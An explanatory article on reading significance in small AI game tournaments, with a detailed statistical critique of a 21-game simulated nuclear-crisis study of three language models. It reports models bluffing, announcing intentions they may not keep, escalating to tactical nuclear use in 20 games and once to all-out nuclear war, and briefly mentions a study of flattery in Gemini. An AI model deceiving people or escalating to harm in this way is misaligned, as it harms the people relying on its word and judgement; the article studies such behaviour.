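# Reading significance and correlation in small game tournaments between AI systems

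## What win rates, p-values and correlations mean when there are few games

In a game tournament between AI systems, researchers have two or more systems play the same game repeatedly and record which one wins. The players are usually large language models, the programs behind chatbots. The games range from poker, mahjong and the party game Among Us to simulated crises between nuclear powers, and researchers use them to study how models plan, bluff, cooperate and escalate. They report the results as win rates, rankings, correlations and p-values. A long game between large models takes time and money, so a tournament often has only a few dozen or a few hundred games, and some pairs of players may meet only five or six times.

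A win rate from so few games reflects both skill and luck, and the statistical problem is to work out how much of it luck alone could have produced. This is easy to calculate if the games are independent, meaning that you can't learn anything about the luck in one game from the result of another. It gets harder when a researcher counts every turn as a separate experiment, or makes many comparisons and reports the ones that stand out.

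A *game* is one complete play-through with a result, and a *match* is a series of games between the same two players. The *unit of analysis* is whatever the researcher counts as one observation, such as a turn, a game, a scenario or a model. The same tournament can look conclusive with one unit and inconclusive with another.

### A match of six games

Suppose models A and B play six games that cannot end in a draw, and A wins all six. The *null hypothesis* is that each model has a one-half chance of winning each game, regardless of the results of the other games. The 2⁶ = 64 possible sequences of winners are then equally likely. A wins every game in one sequence and B wins every game in another, so the probability that one model or the other wins all six is 2/64, or about 0.031.

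That number is the *p-value* of a 6–0 result. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), from the American Statistical Association, informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a data summary would be equal to or more extreme than the observed one. The count above includes sweeps by B because nobody had predicted before the match which model would win, and this makes the p-value two-sided. For a 5–1 result, the count includes the six sequences in which B wins once, the six in which A wins once, and the two sweeps, so the p-value is 14/64, or about 0.22.

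By convention researchers call a result *significant* when p is below 0.05. In a six-game match, only a sweep qualifies.

| Score | Sequences at least this lopsided (of 64) | Two-sided p | 95% confidence interval for A's true win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–0 | 2 | 0.031 | 54% to 100% |
| 5–1 | 14 | 0.22 | 36% to 99.6% |
| 4–2 | 44 | 0.69 | 22% to 96% |
| 3–3 | 64 | 1.00 | 12% to 88% |

The confidence interval in the last column is often more useful than the p-value. It gives the range of true win rates that are reasonably compatible with the data. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) describes it as the range of effect sizes whose own test would typically give p above 0.05. A player who truly wins 54% of games sweeps six in a row 2.5% of the time, and a weaker player does so less often, so the interval for a sweep starts at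 54%. Even after a sweep, then, the interval runs from a player barely better than its opponent to one that never loses. Over many repetitions, intervals built this way cover the true value at least 95% of the time, but this does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% probability of being right.

Error bars in charts of AI results are often narrower than a 95% interval. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo found that when recent charts from AI developers had error bars, the bars almost always showed one standard error on each side of the score. (A standard error is the typical amount by which a sample average would vary if someone repeated the experiment.) Such a bar covers the true value only about 68% of the time. Doubling its length gives roughly a 95% interval in a large sample, but Arawjo warns that this rule is poor below about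 30 observations, so the intervals in the table come from exact counting.

*Power* is the probability that a match will produce a significant result if a difference of a stated size exists. If A's true win rate against B is 70%, which is a large advantage, A wins all six games with probability 0.7⁶, or 12%. In the other 88% of matches, a researcher who relies on the 5% rule will report no significant difference. In a 60-game match, 39 wins are enough for significance, and a 70% player wins at least that many about 84% of the time.

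Low power also weakens claims that a model never does something. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of games has an 82% chance of not appearing in a 20-game tournament. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does the same calculation for safety tests. For a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time, a tester must require 299 prompts with no harmful answer to keep the risk of wrongly clearing it below 5%.

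### What the p-value leaves open

The most common mistake is to read p = 0.031 as a 3.1% chance that A and B are equally good. The calculation assumes that they are equal, so it cannot give the probability that they are. That probability depends on how often researchers match equal players. In 1,000 six-game matches, half between equal players and half between players with a true 70–30 split, the equal pairs would produce about 16 sweeps and the unequal pairs about 59. Every sweep is significant at p = 0.031, but about 21% of them would come from equal players. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found this kind of error widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

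Greenland and colleagues also insist that a p-value tests every assumption behind the calculation, not just the null hypothesis. For the six-game match, those assumptions include that the games were independent, and that the researcher fixed the number of games in advance and would have reported the match whatever the score. If both models are deterministic and start every game from the same position with the same roles, they will play the same game six times, so the score will be 6–0 and the p-value will be meaningless.

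A non-significant result is not evidence that two systems are equally strong. A 5–1 result has p = 0.22, but it fits a true win rate of 80% much better than one of 50%. Two 5–1 matches are each non-significant, but their combined record of 10–2 has p = 0.039. Greenland and colleagues give a similar example of five studies that each have p = 0.10 but together have p = 0.01.

If a study of a real effect is repeated and both studies have 80% power, there is a 32% chance that only one reaches significance, by the same authors' calculation. Two six-game matches between our 70–30 players will both end in a sweep less than 2% of the time, so a failure to repeat the first result would be almost no evidence against it.

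### Why significant results from few games exaggerate

Low power also makes significant results exaggerate the winner's lead. In six games, only a sweep passes the 5% level, so every significant match shows a win rate of 100%. If A's true rate is 70%, its real lead over an even score is 20 percentage points, but the published lead is 50, which is 2.5 times as large. Running the match more carefully doesn't remove this error, because the possible scores closest to 70%, 4–2 and 5–1, are not significant.

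*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) describes this effect in general. It defines the *exaggeration ratio* as the average factor by which significant estimates overstate the true effect, and also considers the probability that a significant estimate is in the wrong direction. Both are easy to calculate for the six-game match.

| True win rate of the stronger player | Chance of a sweep by either side | Share of sweeps won by the weaker player | Exaggeration of the lead over 50% |
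|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 3.6% | 23% | 10 times |
| 60% | 5.1% | 8% | 5 times |
| 70% | 12% | 0.6% | 2.5 times |
| 80% | 26% | under 0.1% | 1.7 times |
| 90% | 53% | practically none | 1.25 times |

When the true win rate is 55%, as in the first row, the worse player wins nearly a quarter of all sweeps, which should worry anyone who compares models of similar strength. The pattern agrees with Gelman and Carlin's findings for normally distributed estimates, where exaggeration becomes a problem when power drops below about 50%, and errors of direction become a problem below about 10%. At the 80% power that public-health studies usually aim for, significant estimates overstate the effect by only 12% on average.

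Whether a sample is too small depends on the size of the effect. A survey of 2,972 people was too small to show whether attractive parents have more daughters. In that survey, 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, against 48% for other parents (p = 0.015). Earlier research on sex ratios suggested that any real difference would be well under one percentage point. Even if the true difference were a full point, a significant result from that survey would overstate it about eightfold on average and have a 19% chance of pointing the wrong way. In a tournament, 60 games are plenty to detect a 70–30 advantage because that effect is much larger.

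Judging how much a result exaggerates the true effect requires a plausible size for that effect from outside the study. Gelman and Carlin recommend basing it on earlier research or other external information, because using the observed 100% win rate would make the power look perfect.

Ranking produces the same bias without any significance test, because whoever tops a table was probably lucky as well as good. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measures this bias on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-engineering tasks, using results for 173 models. Two models shared the lead at 79.2%, and the paper estimates that selection inflated that score by 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. As a check, the paper ranks models on half of the tasks and rescores them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks,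 the winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the paper's correction and 0.73 after it. The bias grows as the number of observations shrinks, and 500 is large by the standards of game tournaments.

### Comparing two records with Fisher's exact test

Many tournaments compare two win rates from separate sets of games. For example, a model might win 8 of 10 games when instructed to play aggressively and 3 of 10 when instructed to play cautiously.

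| | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive instructions | 8 | 2 |
| Cautious instructions | 3 | 7 |

*Fisher's exact test* takes the totals in this table as given: 20 games, 10 under each instruction, and 11 wins. If the instructions made no difference, the 11 wins could have fallen on any 11 of the 20 games, and there are 167,960 ways to choose them. There are 45 × 120 = 5,400 ways to get 8 wins in the first row and 3 in the second. Adding the more extreme splits, 9–2 and 10–1, brings the count to 5,860. The mirror-image tables, in which the cautious instructions do better, add another 5,860. The two-sided p-value is therefore 11,720/167,960, or 0.070.

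So even a difference in win rates as large as 80% against 30% is not significant at the 5% level with ten games on each side. One more win under the aggressive instructions would lower p to 0.020. When one game can change whether a result is significant, the result deserves little trust, whether or not it reaches the 5% level.

A significant result for one system and a non-significant result for another do not show that the first system is stronger. Suppose A beats C 6–0, which is significant, and B beats C 5–1, which is not. The same test can compare A's record with B's directly. Together they have 11 wins and one loss, and under the null hypothesis the loss is equally likely to be A's or B's. The two possible tables are therefore equally extreme, and p is 1.

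Fisher's test is a *permutation test*, which compares the observed result with all the results that reshuffled labels would give. The reshuffling is valid only if the games are exchangeable under the null hypothesis. Entering 300 turns from 20 games in the table breaks that condition. If both players faced the same deals or starting positions (a *paired design*), a test that treats the two rows as separate samples ignores the pairing and usually loses power.

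### Correlation with a handful of points

Researchers also ask whether two measurements go together, for instance whether models that talk more win less often. The usual measure is the *correlation coefficient* r, which runs from −1 to 1. For each model one takes its distance from the average on both measurements, x − x̄ and y − ȳ, and computes

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²].

A correlation of 1 or −1 means the points lie exactly on a straight line, and 0 means they have no straight-line relation. For ranks, the same formula gives 1 when the two orders are the same.

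With few points, large values of r turn up by accident all the time. The University of Connecticut's *r Critical Value Table* lists how far from zero r must be for a two-sided p-value of 0.05:

| Number of points | r needed for p = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 0.878 |
| 10 | 0.632 |
| 20 | 0.444 |
| 30 | 0.361 |

The first entry can be explained geometrically. With three models, subtracting each measurement's average leaves it only two dimensions to vary in. Each measurement then gives a direction in a plane, and r is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. If the measurements are unrelated and normally distributed, every angle from 0 to 180 degrees is equally likely. The most extreme 5% of angles are those within 4.5 degrees of 0 or 180, and the cosine of 4.5 degrees is 0.997. Three models almost on a straight line are therefore weak evidence that the two measurements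 are related.

The problem is worse for rank correlations. Three models can be ranked in six orders, so two rankings have a 1/6 probability of matching exactly by chance and a 1/6 probability of being exact reverses. The two-sided p-value of a perfect rank correlation is therefore 0.33. With four models it is 0.083. At least five models are needed for a perfect match between two rankings to be significant at the 5% level.

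Confidence intervals for r are correspondingly wide. Suppose r = 0.5 across ten models, which a paper might call a moderate correlation. The standard method converts r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)] = 0.549, because the error in z is roughly normal. The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3) = 0.378. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, then converting back to r, gives an interval from about −0.19 to 0.86. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a slight negative correlation to a very strong positive one. An r of 0.5 would need 16 models to be significant. Significant correlations from small samples are exaggerated too. If the true correlation is 0.3, any significant estimate from ten models must either be at least twice that value or have the wrong sign.

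What counts as a data point depends on the claim. For a claim about models, each model is one data point, so a thousand games between ten models still give only ten data points, though the extra games make each model's win rate more accurate.

A single unusual model can also create a correlation. If nine models have every combination of the scores −1, 0 and 1 on two measurements, r is exactly 0. Adding a tenth model that scores 5 on both raises r to 0.79, which is significant at the 1% level, although the p-value assumes roughly normal data and these are not. With so few points, readers learn more from a plot than from the coefficient.

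### Independence and the design effect

Turns within a game are correlated because they share the same opponents, position and earlier mistakes. If a model starts bluffing on turn 3, for example, it will probably still be bluffing on turn 4. So 300 turns from 20 games provide less evidence than 300 independent observations would.

The cost of this resemblance follows from a short calculation. Let each turn's score have variance σ², and let any two turns from the same game have correlation ρ. The sum of m turns then has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², where the second term comes from the pairs. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the game's average:

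(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first factor is what m independent turns would give. The second is the *design effect*, a quantity from survey statistics that *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work. The resemblance ρ, or *intraclass correlation*, is the share of the total variance that is between games. It is 0 if turns from one game are no more alike than turns from different games, and 1 if all turns within a game are identical. The *effective sample size* is the number of observations divided by the design effect.

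With 300 turns from 20 games, there are m = 15 turns per game. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.3 = 5.2, so the 300 turns carry about as much information as 58 independent turns. Confidence intervals should be √5.2, or about 2.3, times as wide as those calculated as if the turns were independent. If a researcher compares two such sets of games and treats the turns as independent, a nominal 5% test will show a "significant" difference between identical players about 39% of the time.

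Longer games hardly help. With 100 turns per game, the same 20 games would yield 2,000 turns, equivalent to about 65 independent ones, and that figure could not exceed 20/0.3, or about 67, however long the games ran. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found an extreme case of this limit when models rated the same item ten times. The intraclass correlation lay between 0.50 and 0.93 on one benchmark, so the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

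ρ varies widely in practice. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values between 0 and 0.20, though with a very wide range. Values can be much higher in AI evaluations. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions for each underlying rule, ρ averaged 0.896, so the whole question set gave about as much information as 130 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation increased the margin of error on a score of 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 points. When each rule counted as one observation, none of the four closest pairs of leading models showed a significant difference.

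Similarity between results in the same group can also make a comparison more precise. *Who Gets Named* (2026) put 120 prompts to four models five times each. For comparisons between groups of prompts, its 2,400 answers were equivalent to only 407 independent ones. The same adjustment would have been wrong for comparisons between models. Every model answered every prompt, so the difficulty of a prompt cancels out of the difference between two models, and the similarity within prompts makes that difference more precise. In a tournament, the design effect penalises a comparison in which each game belongs to one side only, but it does not apply in that form when both sides appear in every group of games.

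*The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery and excessive agreement in Google's Gemini models, shows that ignoring how data are grouped can overstate precision without overturning the main finding. Its tests treated 8,830 responses to 350 recurring prompts as independent. The paper reports that these carried about as much information as 1,716 independent responses, and that its intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. A test that compared the model generations prompt by prompt still found an overwhelming difference.

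The formula is approximate because it assumes groups of equal size and the same resemblance between all pairs of turns within a group, whereas neighbouring turns usually resemble each other more than distant ones. For unequal groups, one can use the average size, or the largest size to be cautious. An estimate of ρ from 20 games is also imprecise. The 300 turns would be equivalent to about 79 independent turns if ρ were 0.2, but only about 38 if ρ were 0.5.

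It is often safest to reduce each game to one number, such as the share of aggressive turns, and analyse the resulting 20 numbers, which avoids having to estimate ρ. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, argues for this kind of aggregation and uses the ecologist Hurlbert's term *pseudoreplication* for counting repeated measurements of one unit as separate units. It also warns about claims about models in general, where each model is a group. With only 11 to 20 models, tests that use clustered standard errors to correct for grouping still give false positives 8 to 12% of the time instead of 5%.

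### How often benchmark papers test their results

AI researchers have used this arithmetic sparingly, though none of it is new. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, narrowed them by keyword and with an automated screen, and had 29 experts read and code those that remained.

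That category includes papers that only printed error bars, so the share that tested a difference for significance may be lower. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, and it stops in 2024, so it cannot show whether habits have changed since. Few of the benchmarks it covers are game tournaments. Missing error bars matter more in tournaments, because chance affects the result of a six-game match more than a score based on thousands of questions. Bean and colleagues recommend reporting the sample size, justifying its statistical power and attaching an uncertainty estimate to every main score.

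## A ranking of three models from 21 simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers and found a "clear performance hierarchy" among them. The models were Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, GPT-5.2 from OpenAI and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

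On each turn, both models choose an action at the same time from a ladder of 30 options. The ladder runs from complete surrender through diplomatic protests, conventional war and nuclear threats to an all-out nuclear attack on the other side's capital. The models also announce what they intend to do, and they may lie. The model that chooses the higher rung gains territory, roughly in proportion to the gap. A lead of five points wins the game at once. Otherwise, the model that is ahead on the last turn wins.

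The simulation also adds randomness to imitate accidents. When a model chooses an action on the nuclear rungs, there is a 5 to 15% chance that the simulation replaces it with an action one to three rungs higher. Payne counted 46 turns with such accidents, and only three games had none.

Each game used one of seven scenarios, which the models read as a briefing.

| Scenario | Deadline | What the briefing says is at stake |
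|---|---|---|
| Alliance leadership test | None | Allies will defect if the leader backs down |
| Power transition, State A rising | None | A challenger's rise, a dominant power's decline |
| Power transition, State B rising | None | The same, with the roles exchanged |
| Strategic resource race | 15 turns | Whoever holds more territory at the deadline takes all the minerals |
| First-strike crisis | 15 turns | The side that hesitates "faces total annihilation" |
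| Regime survival | 20 turns | Defeat ends the government and the country's independence |
| Strategic standoff | 12 turns | A territory essential to national security |

Games without a deadline could run for 40 turns. The 18 games between different models produced these results:

| | Against Claude | Against GPT-5.2 | Against Gemini | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 3–3 | 5–1 | 8–4 |
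| GPT-5.2 | 3–3 | – | 3–3 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–5 | 3–3 | – | 4–8 |

### How often coin flips would produce this ranking

If the three models were equally strong and every game were a coin flip, each model would win six of its 12 games on average. They actually won 8, 6 and 4, so the sum of squared deviations from that average is (8 − 6)² + (6 − 6)² + (4 − 6)² = 8. Under the coin-flip assumption, all 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible sequences of winners would be equally likely, and the p-value would be the share of them with a sum of 8 or more.

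It is easier to count the sequences with a smaller spread, because they lead to only four final tables.

| Final wins, in any order | Spread | Sequences | Share of all sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–6–6 | 0 | 15,184 | 5.8% |
| 7–6–5 | 2 | 74,592 | 28.5% |
| 7–7–4 | 6 | 24,840 | 9.5% |
| 8–5–5 | 6 | 24,840 | 9.5% |

To get these counts, let x be Claude's wins over GPT-5.2, y GPT-5.2's wins over Gemini, and z Gemini's wins over Claude. Claude then has x + (6 − z) wins, which is x − z more than six. The other two totals differ from six by y − x and z − y. All three models finish on six wins only if x, y and z are equal. In six games, a given model can win 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 times in 1, 6, 15, 20, 15, 6 or 1 ways, so the count for 6–6–6 is

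1³ + 6³ + 15³ + 20³ + 15³ + 6³ + 1³ = 15,184.

A 7–6–5 table requires two of the three numbers to be equal and the third to differ from them by one. The 7–7–4 and 8–5–5 tables require three consecutive numbers, in any order. Multiplying and adding the ways as before gives the remaining counts.

The four tables cover 139,456 sequences, or 53%. The other 47% produce results at least as spread out as Payne's, so p = 0.47. Three equally strong models would produce a ranking at least this clear in almost half of all such tournaments. Some model would win eight or more games in 56% of all such tournaments.

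A wider spread of 9–6–3 would still have p = 0.15. The smallest spread that reaches significance at the 5% level is 10–6–2, with p = 0.028. The test therefore has little power. If Claude had a 70% chance of beating each rival and GPT-5.2 had a 70% chance of beating Gemini, a tournament of this size would detect that hierarchy only about 20% of the time. So the results don't show that the models are equally strong, because they would probably look similar even if the models weren't.

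The ranking depends entirely on Claude's 5–1 record against Gemini, because GPT-5.2 split its six games 3–3 with each rival. If Claude had lost two of the five games it won against Gemini, all three models would have finished level. A 5–1 score has a p-value of 0.22 on its own, and when three pairs of equally matched models play six games each, there is a 52% chance that at least one pair ends 5–1 or 6–0.

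Claude won 8 of its 12 games (67%), but the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from 35% to 90%. That interval applies only to games against these two opponents.

### A reversal that rests on six games

Payne argues that the overall totals hide a much larger effect. Claude won all its games without a deadline and lost most of those with one, while GPT-5.2 did the opposite. The table shows each model's record, then the same games split by pair. The last column gives the two-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test, which reshuffles the labels "open-ended" and "deadline" among the games.

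| | Open-ended | With a deadline | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, all rivals | 6–0 | 2–4 | 0.061 |
| GPT-5.2, all rivals | 0–4 | 6–2 | 0.061 |
| Gemini, all rivals | 1–3 | 3–5 | 1.00 |
| Claude against GPT-5.2 | 3–0 | 0–3 | 0.10 |
| Claude against Gemini | 3–0 | 2–1 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 against Gemini | 0–1 | 3–2 | 1.00 |

GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games against rivals. There are 495 ways to choose which four were open-ended. All four are losses in 15 of these and wins in another 15, so p is 30/495, or 0.061. For Claude, there are 924 ways to choose six open-ended games. All six are wins in 28 of these, and all six deadline games are wins in another 28, so p is 56/924, also 0.061.

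The two results, each just short of significance, are not independent, because the same six games between Claude and GPT-5.2 make up half of each model's record. If Claude's record in those games gets worse under deadlines, GPT-5.2's must get better by the same amount. In their other games, Claude goes from 3–0 without deadlines to 2–1 with them and GPT-5.2 goes from 0–1 to 3–2, and neither change is unusual.

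The reversal therefore depends on a 3–0 score that became 0–3. This is the most extreme result possible for six games split into two groups of three, and its p-value is 0.10 because two of the 20 possible arrangements are that extreme.

The opponents also differ between the two conditions. GPT-5.2 played Gemini in one of its four open-ended games but five of its eight deadline games. If Gemini is the weaker opponent, GPT-5.2 would do better in the deadline games even if deadlines made no difference. Reshuffling the labels only among games against the same opponent removes this problem and gives p = 0.05 for both models. That is slightly stronger evidence than 0.061, though the two results still share the same six games.

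Accidents may also have helped GPT-5.2. Two of its deadline wins, both against Gemini, came on turns when the simulation had raised its action from the lower rung it chose to all-out nuclear war. It might have won those games anyway. If Gemini had won both, GPT-5.2's deadline record would have been 4–4, and p would have been 0.21.

The effect may still be real, but its size is almost unknown. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2's win rate runs from 0 to 60% in open-ended games and from 35% to 97% in deadline games. The reported jump from 0 to 75% probably exaggerates the effect, for the reason Gelman and Carlin give for striking results from small samples.

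### Deadline or scenario

Even many more games would not have shown that deadlines caused the change. Each scenario came either with a deadline or without one, so any difference between the two groups of games could be due to something else in the briefings, a problem statisticians call *confounding*.

The briefings differ a great deal. The first-strike briefing says that success requires "decisive nuclear action", and the regime-survival briefing says that "all options must be considered". The open-ended scenarios are about credibility and status. A model that escalated more in the deadline games might have responded to the time limit, the threat of annihilation, or the hint that nuclear weapons were acceptable. The deadline games were also much shorter, averaging 11.1 turns compared with 21.6 for the open-ended games.

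The deadline is a feature of the scenario, so the natural unit of analysis for this comparison is the scenario. There are only seven, three open-ended and four with deadlines. A permutation test at this level compares the actual assignment with all 35 ways to pick three scenarios out of seven. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against a rival and won at least one of its two games in each deadline scenario, so no other assignment gives it so low a score in the open-ended group. The p-value is therefore 1/35, or 0.029, if the direction of the change was predicted in advance, and 2/35, or 0.057, if it was not.

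This is the strongest possible result, but it counts the two power-transition scenarios separately, although they are the same crisis with the roles exchanged. Treating them as one leaves six scenarios and 15 possible assignments, so even perfect separation gives p = 0.067 at best. A small p-value would show only that the groups differ, not that the deadlines caused the difference, because nobody assigned the deadlines to the scenarios at random.

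Payne acknowledges in a footnote that he cannot fully separate the effect of time from the content of the scenarios. He argues that the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make time pressure the more likely explanation.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed more clearly than its results. It crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in all eight games with deadlines, but in only one of its four open-ended games against rivals (Fisher's test, p = 0.018). Including the game it played against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, would strengthen this finding. So there is fairly good evidence that GPT-5.2 escalated more in the deadline scenarios than in the open-ended ones. But the four deadline scenarios have other features in common besides the deadline, and these games can't show which feature mattered.

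The division between the groups may also be less clear. Payne quotes GPT-5.2 on turn 40 of a game against Gemini that he labels "Resource Crisis", although the resource race had a 15-turn deadline. If that game ran without a deadline, the same pair could have played the same crisis under both conditions, which would make it one of the few games that allow a direct comparison.

Running every scenario twice, once with the deadline and once without, and keeping the rest of the briefing the same would settle the matter. Each scenario would then serve as its own control. With seven scenarios, there would be 2⁷ = 128 ways to swap the labels within scenarios, and a change in the same direction in all seven would have a two-sided p-value of 2/128, or 0.016. The simulation allows this design, which would only require removing the time limit from four briefings and adding one to the other three.

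### Choosing the comparison after seeing the results

All these p-values assume the researcher chose the comparison before looking at the results. Payne's research questions are how well the models understand their opponents, how well they know themselves, and whether they behave as theories of international relations predict. None of them mentions deadlines. But he enforced the deadlines in a separate version of the simulation, which suggests he meant to study them. We can't tell from this whether he expected GPT-5.2 to gain and Claude to lose.

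The difference matters because there are 35 ways to pick three of the seven scenarios, and one of them always selects the three in which GPT-5.2 did worst. Barring ties, that division has a one-sided p-value of 1/35 whatever the results are. A researcher who sees the results before choosing how to divide the scenarios can therefore always get a p-value that low, even though it would be rare for a comparison fixed in advance.

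Deadlines are a much more natural choice than an arbitrary group of three, so the real correction should be smaller. The scenarios also varied in whether the stakes were the same for both sides and whether the briefing encouraged defence or pre-emption. Three features and three models give nine comparisons that a researcher might have found worth reporting. If none of the features affected any of the models, the chance that at least one comparison would reach p = 0.061 could be as high as 9 × 0.061, or 55%. It would be lower in practice, because the comparisons overlap and Fisher's test is conservative in small samples.

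New games could test whether GPT-5.2 beats Claude in the deadline scenarios and loses to it in the others. A researcher who wrote down this prediction before running 20 new games of each kind would not need to correct for having searched the original games for a pattern.

### Tactical nuclear use in 20 of 21 games

The tournament's best-known result is better supported. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 20 of the 21 games (95%). In the exception, GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario for the full 40 turns.

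Nuclear weapons were used in 20 of the 21 games, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 76% to 99.9%. Twenty-one games are enough to conclude that nuclear use was common in this simulation, because it happened in nearly every game and the claim does not require detecting a difference between two groups. The conclusion would hold even if several games had gone the other way.

The interval is too narrow if games that share a scenario or a pair of models tend to end alike. A more cautious approach is to count scenarios instead of games. Nuclear use occurred in most games in all seven scenarios, and seven out of seven gives an interval from 59% to 100%. The lower limit falls but stays above half, so "more often than not" is still a safe description.

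The games can't support a claim about AI systems in nuclear crises generally. Payne wrote the scenarios to create pressure rather than drawing them at random from possible crises, and the rules give territory to whoever escalates further. The interval covers the uncertainty from playing only 21 games, but not the uncertainty about results under other briefings or rules.

Payne counts any action at or above the rung for a limited nuclear strike as nuclear use. Two of the higher rungs, Strategic Nuclear Threat and Final Nuclear Warning, are threats, so a model could cross the threshold without using a weapon. An accident could also push a model over the threshold. Someone who wants the rate of deliberate strikes would have to recount the games.

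The other frequencies are less certain. Strategic nuclear threats occurred in 16 of 21 games (76%), with an interval of 53% to 92%. No model chose any of the eight concession options in any game. This result is compatible with a true rate of up to 16% of games, although the models had many chances to concede in each one.

There is hardly any evidence that the models differ in the rarest behaviour, deliberately choosing all-out nuclear war. Only Gemini did so, and only once. Payne treats this choice as part of Gemini's character as "The Madman", and writes that Claude kept a "bright red line" against total war. Each model has 14 records, because its game against itself counts twice. Comparing one event in Gemini's 14 records with none in Claude's 14 gives a p-value of 1. Claude's zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 23%, so Claude might well have crossed that line in a longer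 tournament.

### Ten wins in 18 for the aggressor

In every game the briefing made State A the aggressor and State B the defender. State A won 10 of the 18 games between different models (56%), which Payne calls "a modest but consistent advantage".

Apart from a tie, 10–8 is the most even result possible in 18 games. Eighteen fair coin flips come out 9–9 in 18.5% of cases, and every other result is at least as lopsided as 10–8, so p = 0.81. The 95% interval for the aggressor's win rate runs from 31% to 78%, which includes a large advantage for either side.

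"Consistent" would mean that the advantage appeared repeatedly, for instance in most scenarios or for all three pairs of models, which a single total can't show. If the true rate were 56%, an 80% chance of detecting it would require more than 600 games.

The comparison has the same flaw as the one about deadlines. State A was always the aggressor, and it also had the larger and more accurate nuclear arsenal, while State B had the larger army. Even 600 games would not show whether State A won because it attacked or because it had the better nuclear arsenal. Swapping the roles so that each state is the aggressor in half the games would again fix this.

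### From the limitations section to the headlines

Payne acknowledges the main limitation near the end of the paper, where he writes that 21 games are "sufficient to identify major patterns" but too few for robust statistical confidence in all the findings. That is a fair description of the evidence for nuclear use, but not of the ranking of the three models. Payne calls the ranking clear in the results section, although coin flips would produce one at least as clear 47% of the time.

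The abstract does not give the number of games. It also includes the claim that "high mutual credibility accelerated rather than deterred conflict", which has even less evidence to support it than the ranking. The main evidence is a comparison of the three games in which a model played against itself. Claude's two copies found each other credible, reached the nuclear rungs on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. But GPT-5.2's two copies also found each other credible, and their game lasted 40 turns. Gemini's copies distrusted each other and reached the nuclear rungs on turn 1, sooner than either of the pairs that trusted each other. With one game per pairing, any pattern could come from the model, the scenario or chance.

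King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), presents "the deadline effect" as one of the most policy-relevant findings but omits the footnote about confounding. Its conclusion that testing a model in a single scenario may be insufficient holds whether GPT-5.2 reacted to the deadline or to something else in the briefing. But anyone who wanted to make a model safer by changing how it handles deadlines would need to know which it was.

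Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* reported that Claude was "the most successful model", with a 67% win rate. The article gives the number of games but includes no warning about what so few games can show.

The university and Axios both describe the 21 games as 21 scenarios. There were only seven scenarios, and the models played each about three times, so the study covers a narrower range of crises than readers would think. The 95% figure refers to nuclear signalling in the university's headline and to the use of nuclear weapons in Axios. Both percentages come from 20 of the 21 games, since both sides signalled in 20 games and tactical nuclear weapons were used in 20.

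### Asking the same question five times

Three pairs of models and seven scenarios make 21 combinations, but Payne ran only 18 games between different models, less than one per combination. The results are therefore little evidence of what would happen if the same two models played the same crisis again.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of variation directly, though with single questions instead of games. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI, wrote 76 scenarios about nuclear escalation, along with others about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They turned the 76 scenarios into 5,916 questions by changing the countries and adding or removing certain sentences. Each question asks the model to recommend one of five options, ranging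 from no escalation to nuclear use. The researchers asked eight models every question five times.

All five answers were the same for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. GPT-5.2, the only model that also played in Payne's tournament, gave five identical answers for 47% of the questions and mixed nuclear with non-nuclear options for 21%. Jensen and colleagues conclude that "a single run cannot characterize a model".

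These percentages can't be converted into the chance that a repeated game would have a different winner, because small variations in a long game might cancel out, or an early one might change the rest of the game. But the percentages make it hard to treat the result of a single game as a stable fact about two models, and Payne's deadline reversal depends on six single games.

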